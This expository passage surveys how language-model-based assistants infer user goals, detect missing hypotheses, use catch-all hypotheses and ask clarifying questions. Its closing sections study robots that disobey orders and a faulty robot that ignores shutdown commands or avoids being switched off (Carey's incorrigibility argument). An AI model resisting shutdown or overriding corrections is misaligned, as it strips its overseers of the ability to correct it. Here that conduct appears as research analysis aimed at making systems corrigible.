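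Qwen3.5-27B, the best of the models, found between 44% and 75% of the hidden parts, depending on the setting. It named every hidden part and nothing extra in only 15% to 56% of the problems. With package deliveries, a slightly different prompt wording lowered the share of hidden parts it found from 66% to 48%. Each model gave only one answer per problem, so these are success rates for a single draw. Larger models might score higher. A goal with several parts is also harder to name in full. If a model had an independent 66% chance of naming each of three hidden parts, it would name all three 29% of the time.

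### Ranking with and without the right answer

Ma and colleagues tested the ranking step of GOOD, their system for inferring goals from conversation, on 30 multiple-choice questions. In one version, the candidates were four rewordings of each of the five answer choices, so the right answer was always on the list. In the other, a language model read the question without the choices and wrote ten candidates. The table gives the average accuracy over three runs.

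| Method | Right answer on the list | Model writes the list |
|---|---|---|
| GOOD's pairwise comparisons | 100% | 33.3% |
| GPT-5.4-mini picks the likeliest | 58.9% | 32.2% |
| GPT-4.1-mini picks the likeliest | 63.3% | 34.4% |
| GPT-5.4-mini gives each a probability | 61.1% | 26.7% |
| GPT-4.1-mini gives each a probability | 55.6% | 33.3% |
| GPT-5.4-mini answers directly, with no list | not tested | 36.7% |
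| Model answers from a summary, with no list | not tested | 33.3% |

When the list of candidates included the right answer, comparing them in pairs did about 40 points better than asking a model to choose from the list. When a model had to write the list itself, generating ten candidates and comparing them did no better than answering the question once.

The 33% reflects two kinds of failure, so it doesn't measure coverage. The right answer may have been missing from the ten candidates, or it may have been there and lost a comparison. Missing answers are the more likely cause, since the same method never failed when the answer was among the printed choices. But a model's own wrong candidates may be harder to tell from the right answer than the printed wrong choices.

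The test also has only 30 questions. At that size, a score of 33% has a margin of error of about 17 points, so the differences in the last column could be due to chance. The perfect score is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 10%. Repeating the test three times on the same questions doesn't make the sample larger.

GOOD's ranking test is good evidence that a better scorer can't make up for a missing answer, but weak evidence about how often intents will be missing. A multiple-choice question tests knowledge, and a model without that knowledge can't list the answer, but the manager's goal depends on her situation. A few common intents might cover most of what she would ask for, and the program gets more chances to add the right one as she acts.

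In *Bayesian Model Discovery with Language Models*, Yuh, Park and colleagues (2026) ran a larger version of the first half of this test with a current model. Claude Opus 5.5 proposed 11 equations that might explain ten measurements from a simulated experiment. The researchers then added the true equation to the list. Given 20 measurements, Claude picked the true equation in 79.3% of 217 runs. An explicit Bayesian calculation picked it in 84.8%.

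The calculation was right on 63.0% of problems from ecology and statistics, compared with 18.5% for Claude, but Claude did better on invented laws of physics, by 90.0% to 78.6%. Even with complete coverage, the scorer picked a wrong equation about one time in seven.

### When every hypothesis on the list is wrong

Statisticians call a problem M-closed if the set of candidate models, M, includes the true one, and M-open if it doesn't. According to *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026), scientific discovery is generally M-open, because the available models are provisional approximations. In an M-open problem, the posterior can concentrate on the model closest to the truth even though that model is false.

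The posterior can concentrate on a wrong model quickly. Suppose two wrong models have equal priors, and one makes each observation 1.5 times as probable as the other does. After 20 observations, the better one is 1.5²⁰, or about 3,300, times as probable, so it has 99.97% of the posterior. The comparison between the two is correct, but it is easy to misread 99.97% as the chance that the better model is true.

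*Stacking-Based Weighting for Large Language Bayes in M-Open Settings* shows this happening with models that a language model wrote. It starts from Domke's method of weighting probabilistic programs. The tasks were to predict American counties' yearly losses from wildfires, inland floods and hurricanes, and Qwen2.5 Coder 32B wrote 250 programs for each. The researchers removed duplicates and programs that didn't run, fitted the rest to 20 counties and tested them on ten others.

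They compared the usual Bayesian weights with stacking, which chooses weights by how well the combined programs predict data they haven't seen. Stacking leaves out one county at a time and looks for the weights w that maximise

Σᵢ log Σₖ wₖ × p(xᵢ | all the other counties, program k)

The study's version adds a penalty for moving far from the Bayesian weights and replaces each p with a lower bound, as Domke's method does.

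| Task | Largest Bayesian weight | Largest stacking weights | Score on new counties, Bayesian | Score on new counties, stacking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hurricane | 1.000 | 0.759 and 0.238 | −5.983 | −5.999 |
| Inland flood | 1.000 | 0.588 and 0.412 | −370.340 | −370.340 |
| Wildfire | 0.998 | 0.666 and 0.334 | −177.922 | −177.897 |

The score is the log probability that the weighted programs assigned to the new counties' losses, so higher is better. Bayesian averaging put essentially all the weight on one program each time. Stacking spread the weight over two or three programs and predicted about as well.

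For hurricanes, the program that received all the Bayesian weight after twenty counties got almost none under stacking, yet the two mixtures scored nearly the same on ten new counties. That makes the Bayesian weight of 1.000 look badly overconfident. Stacking avoids some of this overconfidence, but its weights aren't the probabilities that the programs are true, and it can't add a program to the list. The very low scores for floods and wildfires suggest that no program on those lists predicted the losses well, so changing the weights couldn't help much.

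Sometimes the proposer has no way to write the right hypothesis. Yuh and colleagues ran their full system, in which Claude has to find the equation itself, 84 times. In 12 of these runs, the true law needed a mathematical function that the system's notation for equations did not include. They left these runs out when they counted how often the system found the true law, but the system still had to make predictions in them.

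A list that omits the right hypothesis can still be useful if its members are partly right. *Solomonoff-Inspired Hypothesis Ranking with LLMs for Prediction Under Uncertainty* (2025) describes a language model that wrote redundant, overly specific or partly mistaken hypotheses for small grid puzzles. Combining them by weight still gave usable predictions, though the results depended on the quality of the list. Similarly, if the manager wants a one-page version for the board and the program infers the goal "shorten the report", it could do part of what she wants. But if she wants the new figures added, combining the hypotheses "proofread", "shorten" and "print" will not lead the program to add them.

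### Guesses that most models share

The coverage formula depends on q, which is lowest for hypotheses that language models rarely propose. In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) asked 105 models, some as recent as GPT-6.1 and Claude Sonnet 5.5, to name one example from each of 96 categories, eight times per category. Asked for a tree, the models answered "oak" 95% of the time. In 28 of the 96 categories, at least 80% of responses were the same. Parikh also compared 20 of the categories with existing data on people's answers, and the models' answers were more concentrated than people's in 18 of them.

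The major laboratories' main assistants, which go through a lot of training after they have learned to predict text, gave the most conventional answers. In open models with intermediate versions available, answers moved most towards the common ones when developers trained the model on examples of good replies. GPT and Gemini models tended to become more conventional over successive releases, but Claude Sonnet 5.5's answers were, on average, half as common among the other models as Claude Opus 4.5's.

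A prompt for one word is an extreme test, because a proposer is asked for several different hypotheses and has to go beyond its first choice. But models also tend to share a second choice. When Parikh asked for a condiment, 91% of the answers other than "ketchup" were "mustard". Asking for more alternatives may therefore produce the same next few from every model.

Another way to get variety is to raise the temperature, a setting that makes improbable words more likely. Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling More, Getting Less*, found across 14 models that this works poorly. A model gives most of its probability to a few good continuations. GPT-5.5, for example, repeatedly answered "Valparaíso, Chile" when asked for a random city. The other good continuations rank far lower, among bad ones, so a higher temperature makes both more likely.

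They also proved, under simplified assumptions, a limit on the diversity of a model's answers when every valid answer to a task is equally good. Diversity here is the effective number of valid answers that the model gives, divided by the number that exist. If an answer involves m points at which more than one continuation is valid, and the temperature is low enough that nearly every answer the model gives is valid, diversity is at most about 1/2^m. With ten such points, the model effectively covers at most about a thousandth of the valid answers.

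Systems in this field can tolerate more bad output than an ordinary chatbot can, because the scorer can give a nonsensical intent almost no weight. A high temperature therefore wastes calls to the language model but doesn't necessarily produce wrong answers. The model's distribution also contains good alternatives. When Banayeeanzade and colleagues let a model choose only among valid words for the first two steps of an answer, a measure of variety in meaning rose from 0.25 to 0.40, compared with 0.33 for the best ordinary sampling method.

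The evidence that training causes narrow output is mixed. *Is Convergence Inevitable?* (2026) reviews several studies in which training a model on human preferences reduced the diversity of its output, but also a 2026 result in which such models did better than untuned ones when quality was measured along with diversity. A proposer needs both diversity and quality, since an unusual hypothesis helps only if it could be true.

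### People with unusual goals

When a proposer consistently misses certain intents, the same people are affected each time. Suppose nine in ten managers have an intent that the proposer writes in 5% of its draws, and the tenth has one that it writes in 0.1%. With 50 draws, the program misses 16% of intents overall, but it misses 8% for the first nine managers and 95% for the tenth, who accounts for more than half of all misses. The average success rate of 84% would look respectable even though the program would be nearly useless to the tenth manager. SIPS was late to guess uncommon words in Block Words for a similar reason.

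Training a model on averaged preferences can lower q for people like her. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) gives an example in which 60% of raters prefer direct answers and 40% prefer careful qualifications. Training on the average pushes the model towards directness for everyone. The effect compounds for someone in the minority on formality, level of detail and style at once. If each minority were 40% of people and the three tastes were unrelated, about 6% of people would be in all three. *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (2026) warns that where people's values vary, a model with uniform output will lean towards one part of the range.

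Some of the missing preferences are lost only when the model writes its answer. *SPECTRA* (2025) compares two ways of getting a person's tastes from a language model. One asks for a ranked list, which drops the improbable categories. The other reads the probability the model gives each category. The second method matched people's real tastes better, and the gain was 13% to 28% larger for people with niche preferences. However, it needs the category names in advance, so it again relies on a fixed list.

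### One model as proposer and scorer

Many of these systems use the same language model to write hypotheses and to judge them. *Verification Mirage* (2026) tested whether models are more lenient toward their own mistakes. Six models answered medical questions about images, and each then judged wrong answers from all six without knowing which model had written them. After accounting for how lenient each judge was in general and how convincing each wrong answer was, a model was consistently more likely to accept a wrong answer if it was its own.

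Buvanesh and colleagues studied what happens when a language model gets more candidates and more time to judge them. Two small models, Qwen3.5-4B and GPT-OSS-20B, wrote 128 solutions to each of a set of problems in mathematics, programming and puzzles, then tried to pick a correct one. More candidates made it more likely that at least one was correct, but the models' ability to pick it didn't keep up. Even with the study's best scoring method, accuracy levelled off an average of 14.3 points below the share of problems that had a correct solution among the 128.

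To see why, they took pairs of one right and one wrong solution and let p be the chance that the model scores the wrong one at least as high. Then

p = p² + p(1 − p)

The p² term is the squared bias, and p(1 − p) is the variance, which is large when the model gives inconsistent judgments. Judging each solution many times and averaging the scores makes the ranking steadier, so p moves towards 0 or 1 and the variance shrinks. The remaining error comes from pairs that the model consistently gets wrong. The researchers estimate that bias makes up 91% to 99% of the error that would remain with a very large amount of computation.

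A missing hypothesis could be harder to detect if the same language model proposes the hypotheses and estimates their likelihoods. In the manager's case, the model that overlooked "update the figures" might raise the likelihood under "proofread" from 0.05 to 0.3, on the assumption that people paste in figures to have them checked. Proofreading then gets 88% of the posterior instead of 54%. The three products of prior and likelihood also add up to 0.137, close to the 0.157 that the complete list would have given, so the evidence no longer looks badly explained.

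Using a different model as the scorer would avoid only some of this, because separate models make many of the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared models on public leaderboards and found that when two models were both wrong, they often gave the same wrong answer. More accurate models shared more of their errors. Shared errors also limit the benefit of adding a second proposer. If two models each miss 8% of intents and their misses are unrelated, they will both miss the same intent less than 1% of the time. If they miss the same intents, the program still misses 8%.

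## Can the system notice a missing hypothesis, and what should it do then?

A missing intent can show up in the total that the program divides by, but not in the posterior, which adds up to one whatever the list leaves out. That total is the average likelihood of the action, with each intent weighted by its prior. When the manager pastes in her sales figures, the average is 0.157 with all four intents. Without "update the figures", the other three priors rescale to 0.5, 0.375 and 0.125, and the average falls to 0.046.

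The gap widens as she does more. If she pastes in a second block, the four-intent program gives the two actions together a probability of 0.074, while the three-intent program gives them 0.0022, or about 1 in 450. The three-intent program's posterior for "proofread" rises only from 54% to 56%, so a program that reports only posteriors leaves out the low probability of the actions, which is the best evidence that something is wrong.

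But a working program has only the probability that its current list of hypotheses gives the data, not the one a better list would give, and a low probability isn't suspicious in itself. Any particular sequence of 20 coin flips has a probability of about one in a million, even if the coin is fair and the program's only hypothesis is that it is fair. The program therefore needs an estimate of how low the probability would normally be if the true hypothesis were on its list.

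### Comparing the evidence with the list's predictions

A posterior predictive check finds out by simulation. The program draws a hypothesis from its posterior, generates imaginary data from it, and repeats this many times. It then compares the imaginary data with the real data on some statistic T, such as the largest value:

u = P(T(imaginary data) ≥ T(real data))

If u is close to 0 or 1, the hypotheses rarely produce data like the real data. *Calibration, Not Compilation* (Xu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) raises an alarm when u is within 0.01 of 0 or 1 for the mean, the spread, the maximum or the number of zeros.

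For the manager, the statistic could be how many of her first five actions paste in figures. The three-intent program gives each action about a 5% chance of doing this. Two or more out of five would happen about 2% of the time, which is not rare enough to raise the alarm. Three or more would happen about 0.1% of the time and would raise it, but by then the program may have spent several steps proofreading a report with the wrong numbers in it.

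Xu and colleagues tested these checks on probabilistic programs, the kind of hypothesis that Domke's system uses. Their 200 test cases covered 14 kinds of mistake, such as assuming a bell curve for data with extreme values. Every faulty program ran normally, so ordinary software tests caught none of them. Posterior predictive checks alone caught 56%. Adding other checks that need no correct program for comparison raised this to 62%. Adding an automated search through a small library of standard models, to provide a benchmark for predictions, raised it to 78%. With the correct program as the benchmark, the checks caught 88%. They wrongly flagged about 2% of correct programs.

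Another check, simulation-based calibration, caught only 5% when used alone. It draws a "true" answer from the program's own prior, generates data from that answer, and tests whether the program recovers it properly. This is a good way to find faulty arithmetic, but it can't detect a missing answer because every "true" answer comes from the program's own list.

### Errors that raise no alarm

Predictive checks fail when a wrong hypothesis explains the evidence as well as the right one would. In the earlier example, the manager opened the budget spreadsheet to get headline numbers for a one-page version of the report, but the program's list had only "tidy the layout" and "fill in the figures". The average likelihood was 0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.25, which is higher than the four-intent program gave to the pasted figures, even though that program had the right answer. The same problem arose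 with the robot arm when people protecting their own bodies happened to avoid the laptop.

Xu and colleagues call the equivalent fault in their programs "right fit, wrong structure". Two programs can make identical predictions but represent different causal relationships, so no check on their predictions can tell them apart.

Vague hypotheses can also hide an error. A program that predicts a wide range of outcomes is rarely far off, which is partly why the checks caught only 80% of the programs that wrongly ignored differences between groups. In the manager example, the hypothesis "she wants some help with the report" would make almost any action unsurprising. The likelihood rule penalises that hypothesis when a more specific one is available, but if the right specific one is missing, the vague one can score highest without being flagged.

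Detection also depends on which statistics the system checks. One faulty program in the tests reproduced the mean, spread and maximum of the data, and the full set of checks caught that kind of mistake only 26% of the time. Similarly, checking how often the manager pastes in figures would not reveal that she wanted a different tone.

### "Something I haven't thought of"

An obvious repair is to add a general hypothesis such as "something else", which statisticians and philosophers call a catch-all hypothesis. The statistician G. A. Barnard raised the underlying difficulty in a discussion published in 1962 and reprinted in *The "catch-all" factor* (2015). The probabilities of hypotheses add up to one only if the list includes every possible explanation, and he thought nobody could ever make such a list.

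In 1970 the philosopher Abner Shimony proposed reasoning about a limited set of seriously proposed hypotheses plus a catch-all, which says that they are all false. He also suggested giving the catch-all no numerical prior. Its likelihood is even harder to set. Salmon, in *Rationality and Objectivity in Science*, calls it intractable because the catch-all combines every hypothesis that nobody is taking seriously, including those nobody has thought of. Some of them would make the evidence certain and others would make it impossible, so to average over them a scientist would have to guess the future history of science.

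The report example shows how much depends on that number. Suppose the program gives "something else" a prior of 0.2 and the three listed intents 0.4, 0.3 and 0.1. After the manager pastes in her figures, the posterior of "something else" is as follows:

| Likelihood of pasting figures under "something else" | Posterior of "something else" |
|---|---|
| 0.02 | 10% |
| 0.1 | 35% |
| 0.6 | 76% |

The evidence is the same in each row, so the probability the program assigns to its list missing a hypothesis depends almost entirely on a number that somebody made up.

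The 2024 version of GOOD got this number by having a language model play a person with an "Unspecified Goal". That gives a real likelihood, but for the hypothesis that the person has no particular goal. Such a person speaks vaguely, whereas someone whose goal is missing from the list may describe it precisely.

A cruder way is to spread the catch-all's probability evenly over a fixed set of actions, so that with ten actions each gets 0.1. The posterior probability of "something else" is then 35% after one block of figures, 53% after two and 69% after three. The program could call the language model for new proposals once that probability passes one half, even though it can't yet tell what the manager wants.

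Salmon avoids the catch-all by comparing only two hypotheses at a time. The ratio of their posteriors is the ratio of their priors multiplied by the ratio of their likelihoods, and the catch-all cancels out. This is enough to choose between the wave and particle theories of light, but an assistant also has to decide whether its best guess is good enough to act on. The ratio can't settle that, because "proofread" is 1.3 times as probable as "shorten" whether or not the manager wants either.

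### Adding a hypothesis after the evidence

*New Theory about Old Evidence* (Wenmackers and Romeijn, 2016) turns Shimony's suggestion into a formal method called open-minded Bayesianism. Its example is a food inspector who orders five dishes at a restaurant and tests each for salmonella. She assumes that each dish has a 1% chance of infection if the kitchen takes proper precautions and a 20% chance if it doesn't. All five tests come back positive. The probability of this is 10⁻¹⁰ for a careful kitchen and 0.00032 for a careless one, so if she began with equal priors, she is now 99.99997% sure that the kitchen is careless.

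Then it occurs to the inspector that the test strips may be contaminated, which would make five positive results certain. Ordinary Bayesian updating cannot add this hypothesis, because any hypothesis outside the original list has a probability of zero and stays there. In open-minded Bayesianism, she splits the new hypothesis off from the catch-all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Inductive Logic* gives the similar example of doctors who identify a new disease and separate it from "some other cause". The inspector then gives the new hypothesis a prior as if it had been there from the start, scales down the other priors without changing their ratios, and applies Bayes' rule to the evidence she already has. With equal priors for all three hypotheses, the probability that the kitchen is careless falls to about 0.03%.

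In the report example, adding "update the figures" with a prior of 0.2 multiplies the other three priors by 0.8. They return to 0.4, 0.3 and 0.1, and the posterior of the new intent is again 76%.

Wenmackers and Romeijn offer two ways of treating the catch-all. One carries its prior and likelihood through the calculation as unknown symbols, so no posterior has a definite value. The other leaves the catch-all out and treats every probability as conditional on the truth being among the listed hypotheses. They recommend the conditional version for ordinary use and the symbolic one for when the list changes. They accept that the method never determines how much to believe a hypothesis outright. A posterior of 54% for "proofread" then means 54% if she wants one of the three listed things. Their method also doesn't determine when to look for a new hypothesis, although they mention that very low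 likelihoods may prompt the search.

Letting old evidence count for a new hypothesis is risky, because the hypothesis may have been written to fit that evidence. After seeing the manager's actions, a language model could propose "she wants to paste in two blocks of figures and then delete page two", which gives those actions a likelihood of 1. An ordinary Bayesian learner with a finite list of hypotheses is certain to converge on the truth if the truth is on the list. Sterkenburg and de Heide (2021) prove in *On the Truth-Convergence of Open-Minded Bayesianism* that an open-minded learner can fail to converge, even after somebody has proposed the true hypothesis, if false hypotheses tailored to the past evidence keep arriving.

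Their repair sets a new hypothesis's likelihood on the earlier evidence equal to the probability that the learner itself gave to that evidence, and it limits the prior that new hypotheses can take. A new hypothesis can then gain support only by predicting later evidence well. This removes the advantage of an explanation tailored to past results, but it would also slow the food inspector down, since the five old results would no longer count in favour of contaminated strips. She would have to test another dish or, better, a clean plate.

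Another answer is to penalise contrived hypotheses through the prior. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) starts from a class that already contains every reasonable hypothesis, so none ever has to be added. Each has a prior of 2^(−K), where K measures its complexity, and a hypothesis that spells out the evidence gets a tiny prior because it is long. No real program can search such a class. The word-count priors in the systems described earlier are a crude version of this prior, and they would penalise the fourteen-word explanation of the manager's behaviour.

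### New rules when every old one has failed

*Intercepting the Kangaroo* (Cordella and Cappelli, 2026) describes a system that detects when its list of hypotheses is inadequate, asks a language model for additions, and keeps an addition only if it holds up on fresh data. The title refers to the probably untrue story that Captain Cook's expedition asked for an animal's name and wrote down an answer to some other question. In the paper, a "kangaroo" is a word that the learner has misunderstood without noticing.

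The learner, an ordinary program, tries to work out what the words of an invented language mean. The language describes 32 scenes, which differ in shape, colour, motion and number of objects. For each word, the learner starts with 32 possible meanings, such as "red" or "red and fast", and discards any that conflict with what the speaker says about a scene. Two extra words have meanings outside this list. The speaker uses one when a scene has more objects than the scene before, and the other for an odd number of triangles or an even number of circles.

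When the learner has ruled out every meaning on its list, it sends the record of scenes and words to a language model, which proposes up to five new rules in a small formal language. The learner discards any that conflict with the record, then tests the rest on four new scenes. It records its prediction before seeing each answer and accepts a rule only if all four predictions are right and the word appears at least once. The researchers ran the test 30 times for each word with each source of new rules.

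| Source of new rules | "More than before" | "Odd triangles or even circles" | Both words | Wrong meanings accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 of 30 | 0 of 30 | 0% | 0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10 of 30 | 1 of 30 | 18% | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 28 of 30 | 15 of 30 | 72% | 0 |
| List of 537 rules written by the researchers | 30 of 30 | 30 of 30 | 100% | 0 |

Only about 11% of Haiku's usable proposals agreed with the record, compared with 67% of Sonnet's, but the tests rejected every bad rule. The system therefore gave fewer answers with the weaker proposer, but they were no less accurate. With 60 attempts per proposer, zero errors is still compatible with a true error rate of up to about 5%.

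The proposer's success also depended on the prompt and the code that read its replies. Across three versions of these, Sonnet's score on the first word went from 30% to 0% to about 90%. In the version that scored 0%, a sentence allowing the model to abstain had discouraged it from proposing anything, and a length limit cut off its replies before it reached the rules. So a system's coverage can collapse even when the language model stays the same.

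Cordella and Cappelli also studied the case where a wrong hypothesis fits all the evidence. They showed learners only the 24 scenes in which "red and fast" and "red triangle" give the same answer. Two learners that only watched settled on the wrong meaning in all 50 runs. The full system, which could construct its own scenes, eliminated the wrong meaning every time, then either found the right one (28 runs) or gave no answer (22). When they removed the eight scenes in which the two meanings give different answers, the system either reported that both were possible or gave no answer. An assistant can similarly test two possible goals by making a small, easily undone change that the manager would welcome under one goal and reverse under the other.

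This alarm is hard to apply to people mainly because it relies on contradictions, and people make mistakes. The speaker in these tests made none, so a single conflict could safely eliminate a meaning. When a simulated speaker wrongly added or dropped each word 2% of the time, the system still accepted no wrong meanings in 50 runs, but it worked out only 3.5 of the six ordinary words instead of 4.7. At 10% it worked out 1.2 and accepted five wrong meanings over the 50 runs. The manager might paste something into the wrong window, so her program can't drop an intent after one odd action. It has to wait for improbable actions to accumulate and use the check on average likelihoods as its alarm instead of an empty list.

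### Feedback for the model that wrote the list

Detecting that the list is inadequate doesn't show what to add. Xu and colleagues therefore passed the results of their checks back to the language model that had written the program. The message described the feature of the data that the program failed to reproduce, for example that the real data were far more spread out than its predictions, but included no suggested fix. The model then rewrote the program, up to three times.

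The researchers first had nine models write programs from short neutral descriptions of a problem. Between 15% (Claude Sonnet 4.6) and 47% (GPT-4o-mini) of the programs that ran were statistically wrong. The researchers could tell because they had generated the data themselves and had a correct program to compare against. They then compared several kinds of feedback on 98 of the faulty programs.

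| Feedback to the language model | Programs repaired |
|---|---|
| Results of ordinary software tests | 36% |
| Only that the program may be wrong | 46% |
| Test results and a summary of the data | 46% |
| General checklist for Bayesian modelling | 63% |
| Review by another language model | 71% |
| Results of the statistical checks | 84% |

Software tests did worse than no specific feedback, probably because a message that all tests had passed discouraged the model from changing anything. The reviewing model had to guess what was wrong from the program and a summary of the data, whereas the checks measured it.

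The 84% excludes the weakest models, which couldn't use a diagnosis to repair their programs. GPT-4o-mini fixed 18% of its programs when given the results of the checks and 41% without them. In a separate test with deliberately planted errors, the feedback raised GPT-5.1's success rate from 33% to 92% but made no difference to GPT-5.5, which fixed 83% either way. So the method helped most with models that had learned the right kind of program but hadn't used it. A proposer that lists "proofread" and "shorten" but omits "update the figures" is probably in that position, since any current language model has learned that people update reports.

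The program could tell the proposer, for example, that "none of these intents explains why she pasted in sales figures". LLM-SMC-S already does something like this when it shows the language model a failing rule and the observation it failed on. But the program needs a trustworthy likelihood to produce the message, and it may not have one if the same language model writes and scores the intents.

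### Closed and open questions

Asking the manager seems the simplest way to find a missing intent, but whether it works depends on the question. A program that chooses questions by expected information gain picks the one that best separates the intents already on its list. For the three-intent program, "Do you want it proofread?" has an expected gain of close to one bit, the maximum for a yes-or-no question. She says no to that, and then to the next best question, "Do you want it shortened?" This leaves "print copies" with a probability of 100%, so every further question has an expected gain of zero and the program prints the old report.

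Each answer was true, but each left at least one wrong intent on the list, as any question that splits the list will, whichever way the person answers. The program could still have noticed a problem, because it had given only a 5% chance to her saying no both times. Cordella and Cappelli's learner avoids this failure by continuing to test a meaning after it is the only one left. These tests score zero on the information-gain formula, but only they can eliminate every meaning on the list. Here, that would mean asking "So you want printed copies?" before printing.

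An open question, such as "What would you like me to do with it?", lets her name an intent that nobody listed. The formula leaves out this benefit and values the question only for separating the three listed intents, which is worth at most 1.2 bits. Her reply, "put the new numbers in", is improbable under all three, and a scorer that picked the best match might label it "proofread". An open question is useful only if the program uses the answer to generate new hypotheses as well as to evaluate the old ones.

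Open questions also have drawbacks. The manager has to compose an answer, which may be as vague as her first request, "sort out the report". Free-form answers are harder to score than choices from a list.

A simple compromise is a closed question with an extra option: "Proofread, shorten, print copies, or something else?" This also makes the catch-all's likelihood much easier to set, because a person whose goal isn't on the list will usually choose "something else", whereas nobody can say how often a person with an unknown goal would paste in sales figures. If she chooses it 90% of the time when her goal is missing and 5% of the time when it is listed, her answer raises the probability of a missing goal from 10% to 67%. An open question is then worth her time. The option fails if she picks a listed goal that is only close to hers, as she might pick "shorten" if she wanted a one-page version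 for the board.

### Following the inference or the instruction

Sometimes the manager gives a clear instruction that conflicts with what the program has inferred. A 2017 study by Milli and colleagues compares robots that infer preferences with robots that obey, and measures this conflict with two quantities. Obedience is the probability that the robot follows the order, and the autonomy advantage is how much more reward the person gets than if the robot had followed the order. The robot can gain an advantage only if it sometimes disobeys. If its model is correct and people give imperfect orders, that advantage is never negative on average. For example, it is useful for a car to refuse to switch to manual driving when a child presses the button by accident.

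If a robot's hypotheses leave out something people care about, it can leave them worse off than a robot that follows every order. In simulations where people cared about ten features of each action, robots that modelled fewer than ten disobeyed more than they should have. Robots that modelled extra, irrelevant features obeyed more than robots with the correct model, but still did better than robots that always obeyed.

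A robot that acts on its best estimate of a person's preferences will follow an order only if some set of preferences on its list makes that order the best choice. Suppose a program can represent only two preferences about a report's length, "the shorter the better" and "the longer the better". If the manager says to keep it at four pages, that isn't the best length under either hypothesis, so the program will cut or pad the report whatever it infers from her order. Milli and colleagues conclude that including too many features is much safer than including too few. That favours a language model that proposes too many intents over one that proposes too few, although in the simulations the robots had time to learn that the extra features didn't matter.

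They also give the robot a way to test its list of features. It follows the first ten orders exactly. For each one, it estimates the person's preferences from that order alone and checks whether the estimate would have led it to choose the ordered action. With the right features, a simple maximum-likelihood estimate, which ignores the prior, almost always leads to that action. If the estimates often lead to a different one, features are probably missing, and the robot obeys from then on. Otherwise, it starts to act on what it infers. This robot earned more than one without the test when features were missing, and as much when they weren't. The test is attractive because it limits the damage, since a robot that can't find the missing feature can at least stop relying on the others.

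A language assistant can fall back on obedience only if the instruction is clear. It can follow "Keep it at four pages" as written, but if the user says "sort out the report", it has to ask her what she means.

### A learner that overrides a correction

The most important instruction is the one to stop. *The Off-Switch Game*, a 2017 study by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, showed that a robot unsure of a person's goal can have a reason to let the person switch it off, because the order tells it something about the goal. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, argues that this reason disappears when the robot's model is wrong. (CIRL, short for cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the original name of the assistance game.)

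In Carey's example, a robot can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky action worth 2 if a hidden parameter θ is 0 and −50 if θ is 1. The two values of θ are equally likely, and only the person knows which is true. One robot in ten has a sign error in its code, so it calculates that the risky action is worth 2 or 54, depending on θ. Because both are more than 1, the faulty robot takes the risky action whatever it believes about θ, even if it updates perfectly on the evidence in the person's orders.

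A shutdown order worth 0 makes no difference, for the same reason. In 5% of games the robot is faulty and θ is 1, and the person loses 2.5 on average from these games, more than the 2 they could win in any other game. If the programmers instead hard-code the robot to shut down when told to, the person can order the safe action, shut down any robot that disobeys, and gain 0.9 on average.

The same thing happens when the hypotheses are a list of sentences. If every goal on the program's list favours cutting the second page, the program will cut it whatever evidence it gets about which goal is right. If she says "Leave that in", the program treats this as a clue about whether she wants the report shortened or rewritten, and it keeps cutting because both goals favour cutting the page.

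Carey also shows that the test based on the first ten orders can miss an error. Suppose the program records both "update the chart" and "delete the chart" as "edit the chart". The manager updates charts, and the program passes the test by correctly predicting "edit the chart" every time. When it later starts editing charts by itself, it deletes them. If the program instead confused shutting down with a worse action, it could ignore every order to stop and still record its predictions of her as perfect.

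Hard-coding can also fail, because a faulty robot that assigns a high value to its plan will avoid situations in which the person can stop it. Carey considered changing the reward. A large reward for shutting down makes the robot shut itself down even when it works properly. A reward exactly equal to what it would have received by continuing works only if the robot loses some reward by avoiding the button. He concludes that shutdown should depend on a small module whose code people can verify. The module should work even if the prior, the reward and the list of actions are all wrong, and the rest of the system should have no incentive to remove it. He thought such a system was feasible but didn't build one.

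A catch-all hypothesis would help in Carey's first example. Suppose the faulty robot has a 2% prior on "my model is wrong and continuing has a value of −50". It expects a person to order a shutdown 90% of the time if that hypothesis is true, and at most 1% of the time, by mistake, under its other hypotheses. A shutdown order then raises the catch-all to 65%, continuing has an expected value of about −22, and the robot stops. But the programmers had to foresee the kind of failure, choose the value −50, and write this part without a sign error, so Carey's argument applies to the catch-all as much as to the rest of the code.

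The relevant property is corrigibility. In *Corrigibility* (2015), Soares and colleagues call a system corrigible if it "cooperates with what its creators regard as a corrective intervention". According to *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), Carey's result shows that uncertainty about the goal is not enough to make a system corrigible unless the designers specify that uncertainty properly.

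Lazarski and Fisac found a related limit that appears even when the true goal is on the list. Suppose only one action best serves the person's true goal, and it is also one of three equally good actions for a rival goal. A perfectly rational person always takes that action if they have the true goal, and takes it a third of the time if they have the rival goal. Starting from equal priors, a robot that sees the action can become only 75% sure of the true goal. Lazarski and Fisac's solution relies on people choosing actions that will inform the robot, as the paperclip maker did, and on the robot interpreting them that way. It resolves doubt between listed goals, so it doesn't answer Carey, whose robot has no doubt that matters.

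### Letting the person read the list

When goals are written as sentences, the person can catch omissions that the program can't. The manager wouldn't notice a sign error in a reward function, but she can read "proofread 54%, shorten 41%, print copies 5%" and see at once, without a statistic or a second action, that none of the goals involves her figures. Her glance at the list reveals more about coverage than the program could learn from many predictive checks, because only she knows what she wants.

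However, the sentence may not match what the program does with it. When the scorer counted phrases from a list, the manager could have agreed with "make it sound less defensive" without learning that the program was measuring something else. The wording also wouldn't reveal Carey's confused actions, since "improve the charts" looks harmless whether the program would update them or delete them. Words can hide smaller differences too. In the experiments on "wudsy" shapes, people who had learned two different rules both described them as "tallest", and the manager could similarly approve "shorten the report" while picturing a single page for the board.

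The evidence that readable goals help is indirect. GOOD scored high on interpretability, but its tests didn't measure whether users would spot a wrong goal. The tests of OPEN suggest that people are imperfect judges of written descriptions of their own preferences.

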